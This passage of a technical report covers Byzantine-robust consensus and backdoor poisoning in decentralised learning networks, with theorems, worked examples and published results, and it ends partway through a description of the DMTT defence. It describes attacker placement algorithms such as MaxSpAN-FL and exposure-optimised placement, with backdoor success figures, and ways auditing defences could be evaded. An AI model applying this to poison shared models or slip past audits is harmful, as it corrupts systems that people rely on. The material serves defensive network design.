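*Consensus of Multi-Agent Networks in the Presence of Adversaries* (LeBlanc, Zhang and colleagues, 2012) gives the condition that designers use most. If each honest agent has at most $F$ malicious neighbours and the network is $(2F+1)$-robust, local trimming brings the honest agents to agree on a value between their lowest and highest starting values. The number $2F+1$ allows for $F$ outside neighbours that lie and another $F$ honest ones that the agent drops by mistake, which leaves one honest value from outside.

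Zhang and Sundaram (2011), in *Robustness of Information Diffusion Algorithms to Locally Bounded Adversaries*, introduced r-robustness and showed that the condition also covers Byzantine peers. They also proved that trimming can't guarantee agreement unless the network is at least $(F+1)$-robust. Between the two limits, trimming may or may not work, and for every $F$ above zero it fails in some $2F$-robust network.

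### Two ten-agent networks

In a complete network, every agent has a link to every other. For any two non-overlapping sets chosen from ten agents, the smaller has at most five members, so each member has at least five neighbours outside it. The network is therefore 5-robust. No network of ten agents can be more robust, according to *Minimal Construction of Graphs with Maximum Robustness* (Lee and Panagou, 2025). Since 5 = 2 × 2 + 1, the network meets the condition for $F$ = 2.

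The second network has two groups of five. Every agent is linked to the four others in its group and to one partner in the other group. An attacker would have to remove five agents to split this network, so its vertex connectivity is 5. But if the two groups are the two sets, no agent has more than one neighbour outside its own set. So the network is only 1-robust and meets the condition only for $F$ = 0.

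Trimming can fail here even when all ten agents are honest. Suppose the agents on the left hold 0, those on the right hold 10, and all of them guard against one liar. Each agent on the left receives four 0s and one 10, drops the 10 and stays at 0. Each agent on the right drops its only 0 and stays at 10, so the two groups never agree.

The limit of two liars for the complete network is lower than necessary. Zhang and Sundaram proved that trimming also works if the honest agents alone form an $(F+1)$-robust network. Seven honest agents, all linked to each other, form a 4-robust network, so the complete network of ten agents can withstand three liars.

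The network can withstand four liars if they have to send everyone the same value. *r-Robustness and (r,s)-Robustness of Circulant Graphs* (2017) gives a necessary and sufficient condition for this case, called $(F+1, F+1)$-robustness. For any two non-overlapping sets of agents, either at least $F+1$ agents across the two sets must have at least $F+1$ neighbours outside their own set, or every agent in one of the sets must. A collective can therefore tolerate more liars without adding links if it makes its members publish a hash of what they send.

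### Why counting connections misleads

The two-group network has five separate routes between any two agents, but each agent does its own trimming. The five links between the groups connect to five different members of the left group, so each member receives from only one outsider and drops what it sends.

The five routes would help agents that relay one another's messages. Zhang, Fata and Sundaram note in *Robustness of Complex Networks with Implications for Consensus and Contagion* (2012) that a connectivity of $2F+1$ is enough against $F$ liars if every agent knows the whole network and the liars send the same value to all their neighbours. The two-group network could then withstand two liars, but these methods need much more computation than trimming. *A Survey of Graph-Theoretic Approaches* (2022) describes the stronger robustness condition as the tradeoff for an algorithm that agents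 can run with little computation and local information.

The same number of links can also give a more robust network. Zhang and Sundaram showed that an r-robust network stays r-robust when a new agent joins with links to at least $r$ existing members. A designer could start with five agents all linked to each other, which makes them 3-robust, then add five more one at a time, each with links to three existing members, and the network would stay 3-robust.

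| Ten-agent network | Links | Vertex connectivity | Robustness | $F$ that meets the condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 45 | 9 | 5 | 2 |
| Two groups of five | 25 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Core of five, then five with three links each | 25 | 3 | 3 | 1 |

The network with the core has lower connectivity than the two groups, yet it tolerates one malicious neighbour per agent and the two groups tolerate none.

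Connectivity is a better guide when links are random. Zhang and colleagues proved that r-connectivity and r-robustness appear at the same density of links in large networks where every possible link is equally likely. For 1,000 agents, their formula gives a threshold for 3-robustness of about 11 links per agent, although the proof concerns the limit of very large networks. Collectives formed from separate sites or organisations are more likely to resemble the two groups, with many links inside each site and few between sites.

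Building a robust network is much easier than checking an existing one. Checking a network of ten agents directly requires examining 28,501 pairs of sets, and checking one of twenty requires about 1.7 billion. Zhang and colleagues proved that the problem is coNP-complete, so nobody expects a method that is fast for every network. The designer of a large collective should therefore use a construction known to be robust and keep following it as members join or leave.

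### Spectral gap: how fast a network mixes

Robustness is the right measure for trimming, which discards contributions. For rules such as clipping, which keep every contribution but limit its effect, the speed at which information spreads matters more. The spectral gap $\gamma$ measures this speed. If $W$ is the table of averaging weights, $x$ the agents' values and $\bar x$ their mean, one round of plain averaging satisfies

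$$\lVert Wx-\bar x\rVert \le (1-\gamma)\,\lVert x-\bar x\rVert.$$

Gaucher and colleagues define the gap as 1 minus the size of the second-largest eigenvalue of $W$. This eigenvalue is the factor by which the most persistent pattern of disagreement shrinks in each round, so a gap of 0.2 means every round removes at least 20% of the disagreement.

The three-agent line from the start of the report has a gap of 1/3. The agents' values went from 1, 4 and 7 to 2, 4 and 6, so the outer agents' distance from the mean shrank from 3 to 2.

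In a ring of 20 agents, suppose each gives a weight of 1/3 to itself and to each of its two neighbours. The second-largest eigenvalue is

$$\frac{1+2\cos(2\pi/20)}{3}\approx 0.967,$$

so the gap is about 0.03, and halving the most persistent disagreement takes 21 rounds. A complete network of 20 agents with equal weights has a gap of 1 and reaches the mean in a single round, but it needs 190 links instead of 20. Rings also get worse as they grow. With 40 agents, the gap is only about 0.008.

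A network can have a large gap without being very robust. With equal weights, the two-group network has a gap of 1/3, so plain averaging would bring its agents together quickly. But local trimming leaves them stuck at 0 and 10 because it removes the links that would make averaging fast.

One extra link can improve a badly divided network. He and colleagues tested two groups joined by one link, and adding a second link at random raised the gap from 0.0154 to 0.0286.

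### The condition for ClippedGossip

He and colleagues' guarantee for ClippedGossip, their clipping rule, depends on two quantities. One is the spectral gap $\gamma$ of the network that remains when the malicious agents are gone and each honest agent adds their weight to its own. The other is $\delta_{\max}$, the largest total weight that any honest agent gives to malicious neighbours. If $D$ is the average squared distance of the honest values from their mean before the round, then afterwards

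$$D_{\text{after}} \le \big(1-\gamma+c\sqrt{\delta_{\max}}\big)^2 D,$$

where $D_{\text{after}}$ is the distance from the same, earlier mean and $c$ is a constant. The bound guarantees progress only if $\gamma > c\sqrt{\delta_{\max}}$, or equivalently $\delta_{\max} < \gamma^2/c^2$. Halving the gap therefore cuts the malicious weight that the guarantee allows to a quarter.

The proof assumes that the honest agents stay connected when the liars are removed, that any two honest neighbours give each other the same weight, and that each agent's weights add up to 1. It also requires each agent to use a clipping radius that it can calculate only if it knows which neighbours are honest.

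Suppose one agent in the 20-agent ring is malicious. The other 19 form a line with a gap of about 0.009. If $c$ were 1, the guarantee would allow a malicious weight of about 0.008%, but the liar's two neighbours each give it a weight of 33%. In the complete network of 20, one liar has a weight of 5% and the honest agents have a gap of 0.95, so the condition holds for any $c$ below about 4.2. The theorem doesn't give a value for $c$, so it is more useful for comparing networks than for certifying one.

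He and colleagues also proved that a badly placed liar can defeat any method. Suppose two large groups, A and B, are joined by one link, and a liar has one link to each. Everyone in A holds 0. In one scenario, everyone in B also holds 0, but the liar pretends to speak for another group that holds 1. In the other, everyone in B holds 1, and the liar pretends to speak for a group that holds 0. Either way, A appears to have one neighbouring group at 0 and one at 1, so it can't tell the scenarios apart. But the honest average is 0 in the first and 0.5 in the second, so A must be wrong by at least 0.25 in one of them.

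The liar controls only two links, a tiny share of the total. The argument works because A can't check who is on the other end of either link. Signed messages from a fixed list of members would expose the imaginary group, but according to He and colleagues, this requires every agent to know every other agent's identity, and the number of messages grows with the square of the number of agents. Neither requirement seems prohibitive in a small collective with a membership list.

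### How many liars any method can withstand

Gaucher, Dieuleveut and Hendrikx (2024), in *Unified Breakdown Analysis for Byzantine Robust Gossip*, look for the point at which guarantees become impossible. They consider a method successful if using it once brings the honest values closer, on average, to the mean of their starting values. The liars know everything, can work together, and can send a different value to each neighbour. Links are two-way, and all agents exchange values at the same time.

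Their measure is the algebraic connectivity $\mu$ of the honest agents' network, which is the second-smallest eigenvalue of its Laplacian. The Laplacian is a matrix with each agent's total link weight on the diagonal and the negative of each link's weight elsewhere. When every link has the same weight, $\mu$ is closely related to the spectral gap. For the 20-agent ring with a weight of 1 per link, $\mu$ is about 0.098, and multiplying it by the averaging weight of 1/3 gives the gap of 0.033.

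Let $b$ be the largest total weight of malicious neighbours around any honest agent. If $2b \ge \mu$, every method fails on some network with these values of $b$ and $\mu$. If $4b < \mu$, the clipping rule CS₊ succeeds. It sets its clipping radius from the distances to the neighbours. Using it requires knowing $b$, but not which neighbours are honest.

In the complete ten-agent network where every link has weight 1, $\mu$ equals the number of honest agents and $b$ equals the number of liars.

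| Liars | $\mu$ | $2b$ | $4b$ | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 2 | 4 | CS₊ succeeds |
| 2 | 8 | 4 | 8 | Open |
| 3 | 7 | 6 | 12 | Open |
| 4 | 6 | 8 | 16 | No guarantee possible |

In complete networks, CS₊ tolerates any share of liars below one fifth, and no method can tolerate one third. Gaucher and colleagues showed that clipping could close the gap if agents knew which neighbours were honest, but the researchers don't know whether a practical rule could. They also calculated that, for large networks with few links, the guarantee for ClippedGossip is orders of magnitude more demanding than theirs.

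If one agent in the two-group network lies, the other nine have an algebraic connectivity of about 1.7, and $2b$ is 2. These two numbers can't support a guarantee. That doesn't prove that every method fails on this particular network, since a method could use other facts about its links. Gaucher and colleagues make the same reservation, and they leave open how algebraic connectivity relates to r-robustness. (They use the term "r-robust" themselves, but for something different, namely a method that cuts the squared error to at most a fraction $r$ of what it was.)

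Operators can improve the ratio without adding links, because $b$ measures weight rather than the number of liars. They can give less weight to links with poorly protected agents, as long as the honest agents stay well connected through other links.

### Agreement does not mean a good model

All these conditions concern whether agents agree on a value, and they can agree on a bad one. Trimming guarantees only that the agreed value lies within the range of the honest agents' values. If nine honest agents hold 0 and a tenth honest agent holds 10, agreement on 9 would satisfy that guarantee.

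The guarantee also gets weaker as models get larger. Trimming each parameter separately can produce a model unlike any honest one. A stricter goal is to produce a weighted average of the honest models. Gaucher and colleagues cite a proof that repeated exchanges can't ensure this with fewer than $(d+2)F+1$ agents, where $d$ is the number of parameters and $F$ the number of liars. For a million parameters and one liar, that means at least 1,000,003 agents. They therefore ask only that the values move closer to the honest mean.

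More rounds of exchange can bring the agents closer to each other but move them farther from the original mean. In the complete ten-agent network with one liar, one round of CS₊ cuts the average squared distance from that mean to at most 4/9 of its starting level. With further rounds, the agents approach full agreement, but the liar adds a small bias each time. In the limit, the guarantee is only that the squared distance is at most 4 times its starting level, though the actual error may be much smaller.

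Training on local data between rounds adds another source of error. He and colleagues proved that training with ClippedGossip can bring the average squared gradient of the honest agents' combined loss down to roughly

$$\frac{\delta_{\max}\,\zeta^2}{\gamma^2},$$

where $\zeta^2$ measures how much the honest agents' own gradients differ. With the same malicious weight, halving the spectral gap quadruples this remainder. If all honest agents have the same kind of data, $\zeta$ is zero and the remainder disappears. The result assumes that losses change smoothly and that both the random noise in the gradients and the differences between agents have upper limits. It also requires the malicious weight to be small compared with $\gamma^2$.

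A small gradient shows only that training has almost levelled off. The model may still perform poorly or contain a backdoor. The theorems also don't apply directly to a collective like MOSAIC, whose agents have different tasks.

### Trusted nodes instead of more links

An operator who can't add links may be able to protect a few agents especially well and have the others trust them. Lee and Panagou mention earlier work that reached the required robustness with fewer links by using trusted agents, which the others always assume to be fault-free.

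In the two-group network, for example, suppose the operator hardens one agent on the left and its partner on the right. These two trusted agents always use each other's values, and every other agent always uses the value from the trusted agent in its group. Information can now cross between the groups, so they no longer get stuck at 0 and 10. Trimming still protects against values from untrusted agents.

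With these two trusted nodes, the 25-link network can withstand two malicious neighbours per agent. Without trusted nodes, the standard condition for withstanding that many is 5-robustness, the highest level a ten-agent network can have. The argument requires the trusted nodes to be linked to each other and every other agent to be linked to one of them.

If an intruder takes over a trusted node, it becomes the most dangerous peer in the network, because the other agents never discard its values. Suppose all the agents hold 0 and guard against one liar, and the trusted agent on the left starts to send 60. Another agent on the left averages six values with equal weight, so it moves to 10 in one round. If an ordinary neighbour had sent the 60, the agent would have dropped it and stayed at 0. If the intruder sends 60 in every round, the whole network ends up at 60.

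The operator can limit this risk by using three trusted nodes and having each agent take the median of their values. An intruder would have to control two of them. If each node has an independent 2% chance of being compromised in a year, the chance of a takeover is about 0.1%, compared with 4% for two nodes that the others trust unconditionally. But every agent needs links to all three, which reduces the saving, and the risks may not be independent. The agents can also clip what trusted nodes send, so that a compromised node shifts their parameters slowly and the operator has time to notice.

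### Mapping a network when peers lie about it

These calculations require a map of the network, and agents that relay messages need one too. If no central operator keeps the map, the agents must build it from one another's reports, and a liar can invent links, deny real ones or alter the reports it passes on.

Agents can protect themselves by recording the route of each report. Suppose at most $F$ agents lie, and each agent knows for certain which neighbour sent it each message.

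1. Every agent sends out a list of its neighbours.
2. Whoever passes the list on adds the name of the neighbour it came from.
3. A receiver believes a list that comes directly from its author. Otherwise it waits until identical copies have arrived over $F+1$ routes with no intermediate agent in common.

A liar can't keep its own name off the route, because the next honest agent adds it. Every forged copy therefore has a liar on its route, so with $F$ liars, forged copies can arrive by at most $F$ separate routes. An honest agent's true list gets through if the vertex connectivity is at least $2F+1$, since $F+1$ separate routes remain even if the liars block $F$ of them. Zhang and Sundaram note that with a connectivity of $2F$ or less, $F$ liars can prevent some agents from correctly receiving what others send.

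With a connectivity of only $F+1$, honest agents can still detect a conflict when a list is forged, because at least one true copy arrives, but they can't tell which version is false. The two-group network has a connectivity of 5, so its honest agents could correctly map the links among themselves despite two liars. The network with the core of five has a connectivity of 3, so its honest agents could do this despite one liar, but with two liars they could only detect a conflict.

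Signed lists reduce the connectivity required. If the agents already know one another's public keys, a relay can block a list but can't alter it, so one honest route is enough, and a connectivity of $F+1$ guarantees one. The map will still be unreliable around the liars, because two liars can both confirm a link that doesn't exist, and one liar can deny its link to an honest agent. A designer should therefore calculate the network's tolerance only from links that both ends confirm, and then check how much remains if any $F$ agents are lying.

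## How network shape and attacker placement change the damage

Theorems about r-robustness and the spectral gap cover the worst placement of hostile agents that their conditions allow. Experiments can show how much placement matters. In one comparison, the same attack by the same number of hostile agents succeeded on 16% of triggered inputs with one placement and 82% with another.

### Early tests of gossip learning

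Pham, Potop-Butucaru and colleagues (2024), in *Data Poisoning Attacks in Gossip Learning*, simulated 100 or 150 agents that learned to recognise handwritten digits from similar data. Up to 30% of the agents were malicious, and these stamped a nine-pixel pattern on a fifth of their images, relabelled those images as 0, and otherwise followed the protocol.

With the attackers in random positions, a small-world network (mostly local links, plus some random long ones) resisted the backdoor best, and a network with hubs, where a few agents had most of the links, resisted it worst. Among the four networks without hubs, the weakest was the one in which every agent sent to 20 others. When agents sent whole models, the backdoor spread easily and accuracy on clean images also fell. When they instead split their models into many parts and sent one at a time, the backdoor worked on only 10 to 20% of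 triggered images in the four networks without hubs, which was still 10 to 20 times the error rate without attackers.

The attackers' positions mattered most in the network with hubs. Moving the attackers from random positions to the best-connected ones raised backdoor success by 48 percentage points on average. It also cut accuracy on clean images by 38 points, which honest agents would have noticed. In the small-world network, the same move changed the two figures by only 1 and 6 points, though the paper is inconsistent about which figure changed by 1 point and which by 6.

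Pham and colleagues also let agents drop out at random, leaving each online in about a fifth of the rounds. In the network with hubs, 40 attackers in random positions did only about 5% more harm than 20 in the best-connected positions.

Syros, Yar and colleagues studied the same question in *Backdoor Attacks in Peer-to-Peer Federated Learning* (2024). According to Gabrielli and Tolomei's *Optimizing Byzantine Node Placement in Decentralized Federated Learning* (2026), Syros and colleagues chose which agents to capture by several measures of importance, including the number of links and PageRank, which gives more credit for links from important agents. The choice substantially changed how well the backdoor worked. These measures all rate each agent separately, which can mislead an attacker who captures several.

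### Spreading attackers apart

*Adversarial Node Placement in Decentralized Federated Learning* (Piaseczny, Ruzomberka and colleagues, 2025) introduces MaxSpAN-FL, an attack that keeps attackers away from each other.

1. The attacker divides the number of agents by the number it can capture. With 25 agents and 5 captures, the result is 5.
2. For every agent, it marks out a region of about that many nearby agents.
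3. It captures one agent at random, then repeatedly captures the agent whose region overlaps least with the regions it already holds.

In a second version, captured positions can then shift to more central neighbours, depending on the shape of the network.

Piaseczny and colleagues tested both versions on 25 agents that learned to classify pictures of clothing using a form of plain averaging. The five attackers trained on altered images and ignored what others sent. In networks where agents linked to others nearby, honest agents' final accuracy was 20.6% with spread-out attackers, 21.4% with randomly placed ones and 34.3% with the most central ones. Spread-out attackers did only slightly more final damage than randomly placed ones, but they did it sooner. In networks where newcomers linked mainly to well-connected agents, central attackers did the most harm, lowering final accuracy to 19.3%,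 compared with 21.1% for randomly placed ones. In networks with purely random links, position made little difference.

Spreading attackers out gave a greater advantage in some larger networks. With 50 agents and 5 attackers, the second version caused about 45% more cumulative accuracy loss than random placement. When honest agents had different data, the gap between strategies narrowed, and the strongest attack did less damage as the network became denser, perhaps because honest agents exchanged more with one another.

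### Why the most central agents need not do the most harm

Central agents often share neighbours, so capturing the most central ones may not reach the most honest agents. Suppose two hubs link to each other and to the same six agents, while a less central agent links to one of those six and to four agents that neither hub links to. An attacker who captures both hubs directly reaches six of the 11 honest agents, while one who captures a hub and the less central agent reaches all 11.

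Averaging weights can also cancel much of a hub's advantage. Gabrielli and Tolomei used a common rule that gives each link a weight of 1/(1 + n), where n is the number of links at its better-connected end. A hub with 20 neighbours then has a weight of at most 1/21 in each neighbour's average, or 0.95 in total. An agent with four neighbours, none better connected than itself, has a weight of 1/5 in each, or 0.8 in total. That is at least 84% of the hub's immediate influence, with a fifth of the links.

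If every agent instead gave equal weight to each model it held, a hub whose 20 neighbours had no other links would have a weight of 1/2 in each neighbour's average, or 10 in total. A designer can therefore make a hub less dangerous by changing the weights, but this also weakens the hub's useful contributions.

Piaseczny and colleagues offer a proof that capturing the agents with the highest eigenvector centrality, a measure similar to PageRank, isn't generally the best attack. Their experiments are better evidence for this claim, because the proof assumes that all agents have the same number of links. In such a network, all agents also have the same eigenvector centrality, so an attacker has no most central agents to capture.

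### Choosing positions by total exposure

Gabrielli and Tolomei rate a whole set of attackers at once, by how much weight honest agents give them over the length of a training run. If $W$ is the table of averaging weights, $H$ the set of honest agents, $B$ the set of attackers and $T$ the number of rounds, the score is

$$\Phi_T = \frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ \sum_{i\in H}\sum_{k\in B} (W^t)_{ik}.$$

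The entry $(W^t)_{ik}$ is the weight that reaches agent $i$ from agent $k$ over $t$ rounds, along all routes.

In the three-agent line A–B–C from the start of the report, an attacker at B has an average weight of 0.33 in the other two agents in every round. An attacker at A starts with 0.17, because C isn't its neighbour, and rises to 0.22 and 0.26 in the next two rounds. Over three rounds, these weights add up to 1.00 for B and 0.65 for A. In later rounds A's weight also approaches 0.33, so position matters most in short runs.

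There are more than two million ways to place five attackers among 50 agents, so the search adds attackers one at a time, each in the position that raises the score most. It then tries swapping individual attackers until no swap raises the score further.

The main tests had 50 agents, five of them malicious, and agents averaged four to five links each. They learned to recognize handwritten digits for 30 rounds from similar data, using plain averaging. The backdoor trigger was a white square in the corner of the image. The table shows backdoor success on honest agents.

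| Network | Random positions | Most links | Highest eigenvector centrality | Spread apart | Optimised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten groups of five in a ring | 39% | 37% | 27% | 43% | 44% |
| Ten groups of five, each linked to four others | 41% | 39% | 33% | 46% | 45% |
| Newcomers link to popular agents | 20% | 50% | 39% | 34% | 60% |
| Five uneven communities | 27% | 56% | 47% | 30% | 65% |
| Core and periphery | 17% | 50% | 47% | 32% | 61% |
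| Links between nearby agents | 32% | 29% | 15% | 36% | 49% |

Each figure is an average of five runs, and some are imprecise. The 30% for spread-out attackers in the uneven communities has a margin of 23 points either way.

The core-and-periphery network looks safest when attackers take random positions, but it is one of the two or three worst when they choose their positions well. A designer who tested only random positions would therefore pick the wrong network for defending against a determined attacker.

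In the two networks made of equal groups, position matters much less. Five attackers in five different groups share a group with 20 of the 45 honest agents, or 44%, which is almost exactly the attack's success rate in the ring of groups. For random positions, which sometimes put two attackers in one group, the same calculation gives 36%, close to the measured 39%. This suggests that the backdoor spread through the groups it entered but seldom far beyond them, although an average over all agents can't prove it.

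### A distance filter with the attackers moved

Gabrielli and Tolomei also tested BALANCE, the rule that accepts only models close to the receiver's own. They used 20 agents, four of them malicious, and compared the attacker positions from the original BALANCE experiments with optimised ones. Optimising the positions raised backdoor success from 39.2% to 99.8% in a network with random links, and from 16.0% to 82.4% in a ring.

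In a ring, for example, four attackers side by side are linked to only two honest agents. If the four are spaced evenly, they are linked to eight, and every honest agent is within two steps of an attacker.

These figures come from running BALANCE with settings that let in more from neighbours than the defaults would. The starting threshold was 1.5 times the length of the receiver's parameter vector, five times the default, and it shrank more slowly. The receiver's own model had a weight of 0.25 instead of 0.5. The comparison between positions is still fair because the settings were the same for both, but a stricter threshold might have stopped more of the attack. Under these settings, BALANCE sometimes let through more of the backdoor than plain averaging did.

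### How far a backdoor travels

If honest training gradually erases a backdoor, distant agents receive less of it. Pan and Tang (2026), in *Beyond Passive Aggregation*, model this like an epidemic. If $s(t)$ lists the strength of the backdoor in each agent after round $t$, then

$$s(t+1) = (I-\Lambda)\,W s(t) + u.$$

Averaging with weights $W$ spreads the backdoor between agents. Training removes a share $\lambda$ of it from each honest agent, as given by the matrix $\Lambda$, and attackers add the amounts in $u$. With a single attacker that contributes $u$ per round, the backdoor's strength in an honest agent $d$ links away is at most $u(1-\lambda)^d/\lambda$.

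Suppose the attacker in the three-agent line adds 1 per round and training removes 20%. If the attacker is in the middle, the other two agents both settle at 2.0. If it is at one end, the nearer agent settles at 2.5 and the farther one at 1.5. The total is 4 either way. In this model, the long-run total is the same for every connected network with symmetric weights and equal fading, so moving the attacker only redistributes the poison.

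Redistribution can still change the number of agents with a working backdoor. If the trigger needs a strength of 1.8 to work, the attacker in the middle compromises two agents and the attacker at the end compromises only one. Pan and Tang found evidence of such a threshold in convolutional networks, a type of model often used for images, where attack success jumped as exposure rose. In transformers, the type used for most language models, attack success rose smoothly.

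Distance protects agents only from backdoors that fade. With a fading rate of 1% instead of 20%, the long-run total in the example is 99 instead of 4, and each additional link weakens the backdoor very little. Since hardened backdoors can survive later training nearly intact, a designer shouldn't rely on a long route to weaken them.

### When plain averaging beats the robust rules

The shape of a network can reverse the ranking of defences. Peng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Topology-Independent Robustness of the Weighted Mean under Label Poisoning Attacks*, trained ten agents on handwritten digits, giving each agent only one digit. One agent had flipped labels, with every digit $b$ relabelled as $9-b$, but otherwise followed the protocol.

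One study compared averaging with five robust rules, including the trimmed mean and clipping, on two graphs. In the two-castle graph, which is densely connected, honest agents linked to the poisoned one combine at least nine models, counting their own. In the fan graph, the poisoned agent is at the centre and is linked to each of the other nine, which form a line. Averaging remained accurate on both graphs. On the fan graph, the robust rules lost much of their accuracy and were less accurate than averaging.

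Peng and colleagues explain this by comparing the poisoned share of the whole network with the poisoned share of one receiver's inputs. One agent in ten is poisoned. With symmetric weights, averaging eventually gives every agent's data equal influence, so the poisoned data have a tenth of the total influence wherever they enter. A robust rule, by contrast, uses only the models available to one receiver. At each end of the fan's line, the receiver combines its own model with one honest model and the poisoned one, so a third of its inputs are poisoned. Since every honest agent has a different digit, the honest models look unusual too.

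When data differ this much, the error that remains after averaging grows with the square of the attackers' share of the whole network. For the best rule in a broad class of robust rules, the remaining error grows with the square of the attackers' worst local share. On the fan, these squares are 0.010 and 0.111, a ratio of 11. On the two-castle graph, where the worst local share is one ninth, they are 0.010 and 0.012. The proofs leave out constant factors, so these ratios indicate only the direction of the effect. The honest agents on the fan are also too poorly connected for the robust rules' guarantee to apply.

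The result depends on both the data and the attack. When all agents had similar data, robust rules did better than averaging on the fan network. An agent with flipped labels can do only limited harm because it still trains and averages honestly, whereas a Byzantine peer could move a plain average to any value. The study therefore supports averaging when agents have very different data and bad labels are the main risk, but not when peers may misreport their models.

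### Auditing from well-placed agents

Testing every neighbour in every round takes a lot of computation, so Pan and Tang assign the work to a few auditing agents. An auditor runs a neighbour's model on secret inputs and makes three measurements:

- How confident the model is about random noise. An honest model should be unsure, while a backdoored one may favour the attacker's output.
- How its answers react to small disturbances of its internal activations. This targets attackers who have trained their models to look unsure about noise.
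- Whether a few activations are extreme, since a faint trigger needs large weights to change the output.

The auditor compares each result with the median for the neighbours it tested, updates a trust score, and imports only from neighbours above a threshold. It tests trusted neighbours more often but occasionally retests the others, so an honest agent can recover from a bad score. Agents that lack the resources to run audits give most of their weight to neighbours that do, so each needs a link to at least one auditor.

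Pan and Tang place auditors at hubs and bottlenecks, with different strategies for networks with hubs, networks whose nodes all have the same number of links, and grids. They describe the results as highly competitive with leading defences against adaptive backdoors. Their claim that secret inputs make targeted evasion practically impossible is too strong, because the proofs by Goldwasser and colleagues describe backdoors that no efficient tester can find by running the model, even if the attacker never learns the test inputs.

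The trust score also needs calibration. A neighbour whose distance from the median is exactly typical on all three measurements receives a reward of $e^{-3}$, or about 0.05, but every neighbour starts with a trust score of 0.5. An ordinary honest neighbour could therefore lose most of its initial trust, and a threshold near 0.5 would exclude it. An intruder who captures an auditor gains the same power as one who captures a trusted node.

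An operator can look for the positions that most need protection by running the attacker's placement algorithm. After securing those agents, the operator should run the algorithm again without them, because an attacker will move on to the next-best positions. Piaseczny and colleagues also suggest, without having tested it, adding bait agents that look like attractive targets but exchange nothing with the others.

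### Networks of language-model agents

Network shape also affects language-model agents that exchange messages instead of parameters. In *NetSafe*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) connected six agents that ran GPT-4o-mini, a small model, and made one of them spread false answers for ten rounds. On factual questions, the honest agents' accuracy fell from 95.0% to 66.8% in a star-shaped network and from 93.5% to 84.2% in a chain. Yu and colleagues conclude that less connected networks tend to be safer. However, the complete network, in which every agent is linked to every other, finished at 80.4%, well above the star, and did best of all five networks on mathematics. Their centrality scores also imply that the attacker sat at the hub of the star and at the end of the chain, so the comparison mixes the effect of shape with that of position. The results don't carry over directly to shared parameters,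 because an agent can reject a message it reads, while averaging gives it no such chance to reject a hidden trigger. In these experiments, the honest agents almost never accepted biased statements, and on factual questions even the attacker became more accurate after hearing from the others.

### Choosing a network

The table compares five options for 50 agents. It uses the averaging weights from Gabrielli and Tolomei's tests, except in the last row, where each agent gives equal weight to its own model and four others. New skills and poisoned contributions spread along the same links, so the second column applies to both.

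| Network | Rounds to reach everyone | Immediate weight of one captured agent |
|---|---|---|
| Dense: every agent linked to every other | 1 | 2% in all 49 others |
| Sparse: a ring | 25 | 33% in two others |
| Hub-based: one hub linked to everyone | 1 from the hub, 2 from the rest | Hub: 2% in all 49 others. Any other agent: 2% in the hub |
| Clustered: ten groups of five in a ring | Up to 11 | About 20% in four others |
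| Re-drawn: four random neighbours every round | About 4 | 20% in about four others, who change every round |

Skills spread fastest in a fully connected network, and no position gives an attacker an advantage. Each agent also receives many honest models to compare with a bad one, which helps robust rules. However, 50 agents need 1,225 links, and each agent must handle 49 models per round. If a poisoned contribution gets past the checks, it reaches every agent before any of them can react.

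Attacks spread slowly around a ring, which gives the operator time to notice and stop them, but useful skills spread just as slowly. A captured agent also supplies a third of each neighbour's new model, and a receiver with only two neighbours has little honest evidence to weigh against a poisoned contribution.

Hubs let agents share quickly with few links, though these weights heavily dilute each contribution. They suit an operator who can protect them much better than the other agents. Otherwise they are obvious targets for an attacker, as the jump from 17% to 61% in the core-and-periphery network shows. Hubs can also emerge when all agents have the same links, as the preferred sources in MOSAIC did.

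Dividing a network into groups limits the spread of both skills and poison between them. In Gabrielli and Tolomei's tests, the two networks of equal groups had the lowest backdoor success under the most effective attack on each network, at about 45 to 46%. Groups are therefore a sensible choice when the members of each group need similar skills. When members need skills from other groups, robust rules can hinder that learning, as in the two-group tests by He and colleagues.

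With random re-drawing, agents exchange parameters with different peers every round, so an attacker can't gain a lasting advantage from its position. Suppose five of the 50 agents are hostile and each agent has four neighbours. The chance that an agent draws at least two hostile neighbours is 4.7%. In a fixed random network, about one agent in 20 would have two or more hostile neighbours throughout training. With re-drawing, every agent has that many in about one round in 20, and 76% of agents do at least once over 30 rounds.

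Re-drawing the network's links exposes nearly all agents to poisoned parameters occasionally, instead of exposing a few heavily. This helps if honest training repairs the damage between exposures, but it may do harm if importing poisoned parameters once is enough to plant a lasting backdoor.

The placement studies offer only indirect evidence on re-drawing the links between agents. Piaseczny and colleagues removed random agents and links after the attacker had chosen its positions. In networks that linked nearby agents, honest agents' accuracy against the second version of MaxSpAN-FL rose from 21.9% with few failures to 27.6% with many, as the chosen positions became less suitable. But they changed the network only once, and the failures may also have removed some attackers. In the tests by Pham and colleagues, where the set of online agents changed every round, backdoor success stayed close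 to its level in a stable network unless agents sent whole models. Re-drawing also requires a fair way to pick neighbours, since an attacker who can influence the draw could take part in far more than its share of exchanges.

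## Combining the defences and testing them together

A defended agent usually runs several checks, and these can fail together in ways that testing each one separately doesn't reveal. If a source list admits half of the useful peers and a distance limit rejects half of those, the agent keeps only a quarter. DMTT (Dynamic MURMURA with Trusted Topology), which Vaishnav and colleagues published in August 2026, is a good case to study because it combines a map of the network, a record on each peer, a test of each model and a limit on its size. It is designed for devices that move, so each agent's neighbours change from round to round.

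### One round of DMTT

1. The agent updates its estimate of each link's reliability. The new estimate is 90% of the old one plus 10% of the latest result, which is 1 if a message got through and 0 if it didn't.
2. When a link appears or disappears, the agent broadcasts a signed claim about it, with a version number. Ideally the agents at both ends sign.
3. The agent weighs the claims it has received about links it can't observe.
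4. It updates its trust in each peer as a source of such claims, using the Beta formula with a forgetting factor of 0.9. It lowers the result if there is too little evidence.
5. It trains on its own data and exchanges models with its neighbours.
6. It runs each neighbour's model on its own held-out data and computes MURMURA's compatibility score.
7. It rejects a model if the compatibility score is below 60% of its own model's score, if its trust in the sender is below 0.25, or if the model's parameter vector is more than five times as long as its own.
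8. It ranks the remaining peers and keeps at most five.
9. It averages the models, with half the weight on its own and the other half divided among the peers it kept.

The ranking in step 8 uses the score

$$q = 0.4\,s + 0.3\,T + 0.2\,p - 0.1\,c,$$

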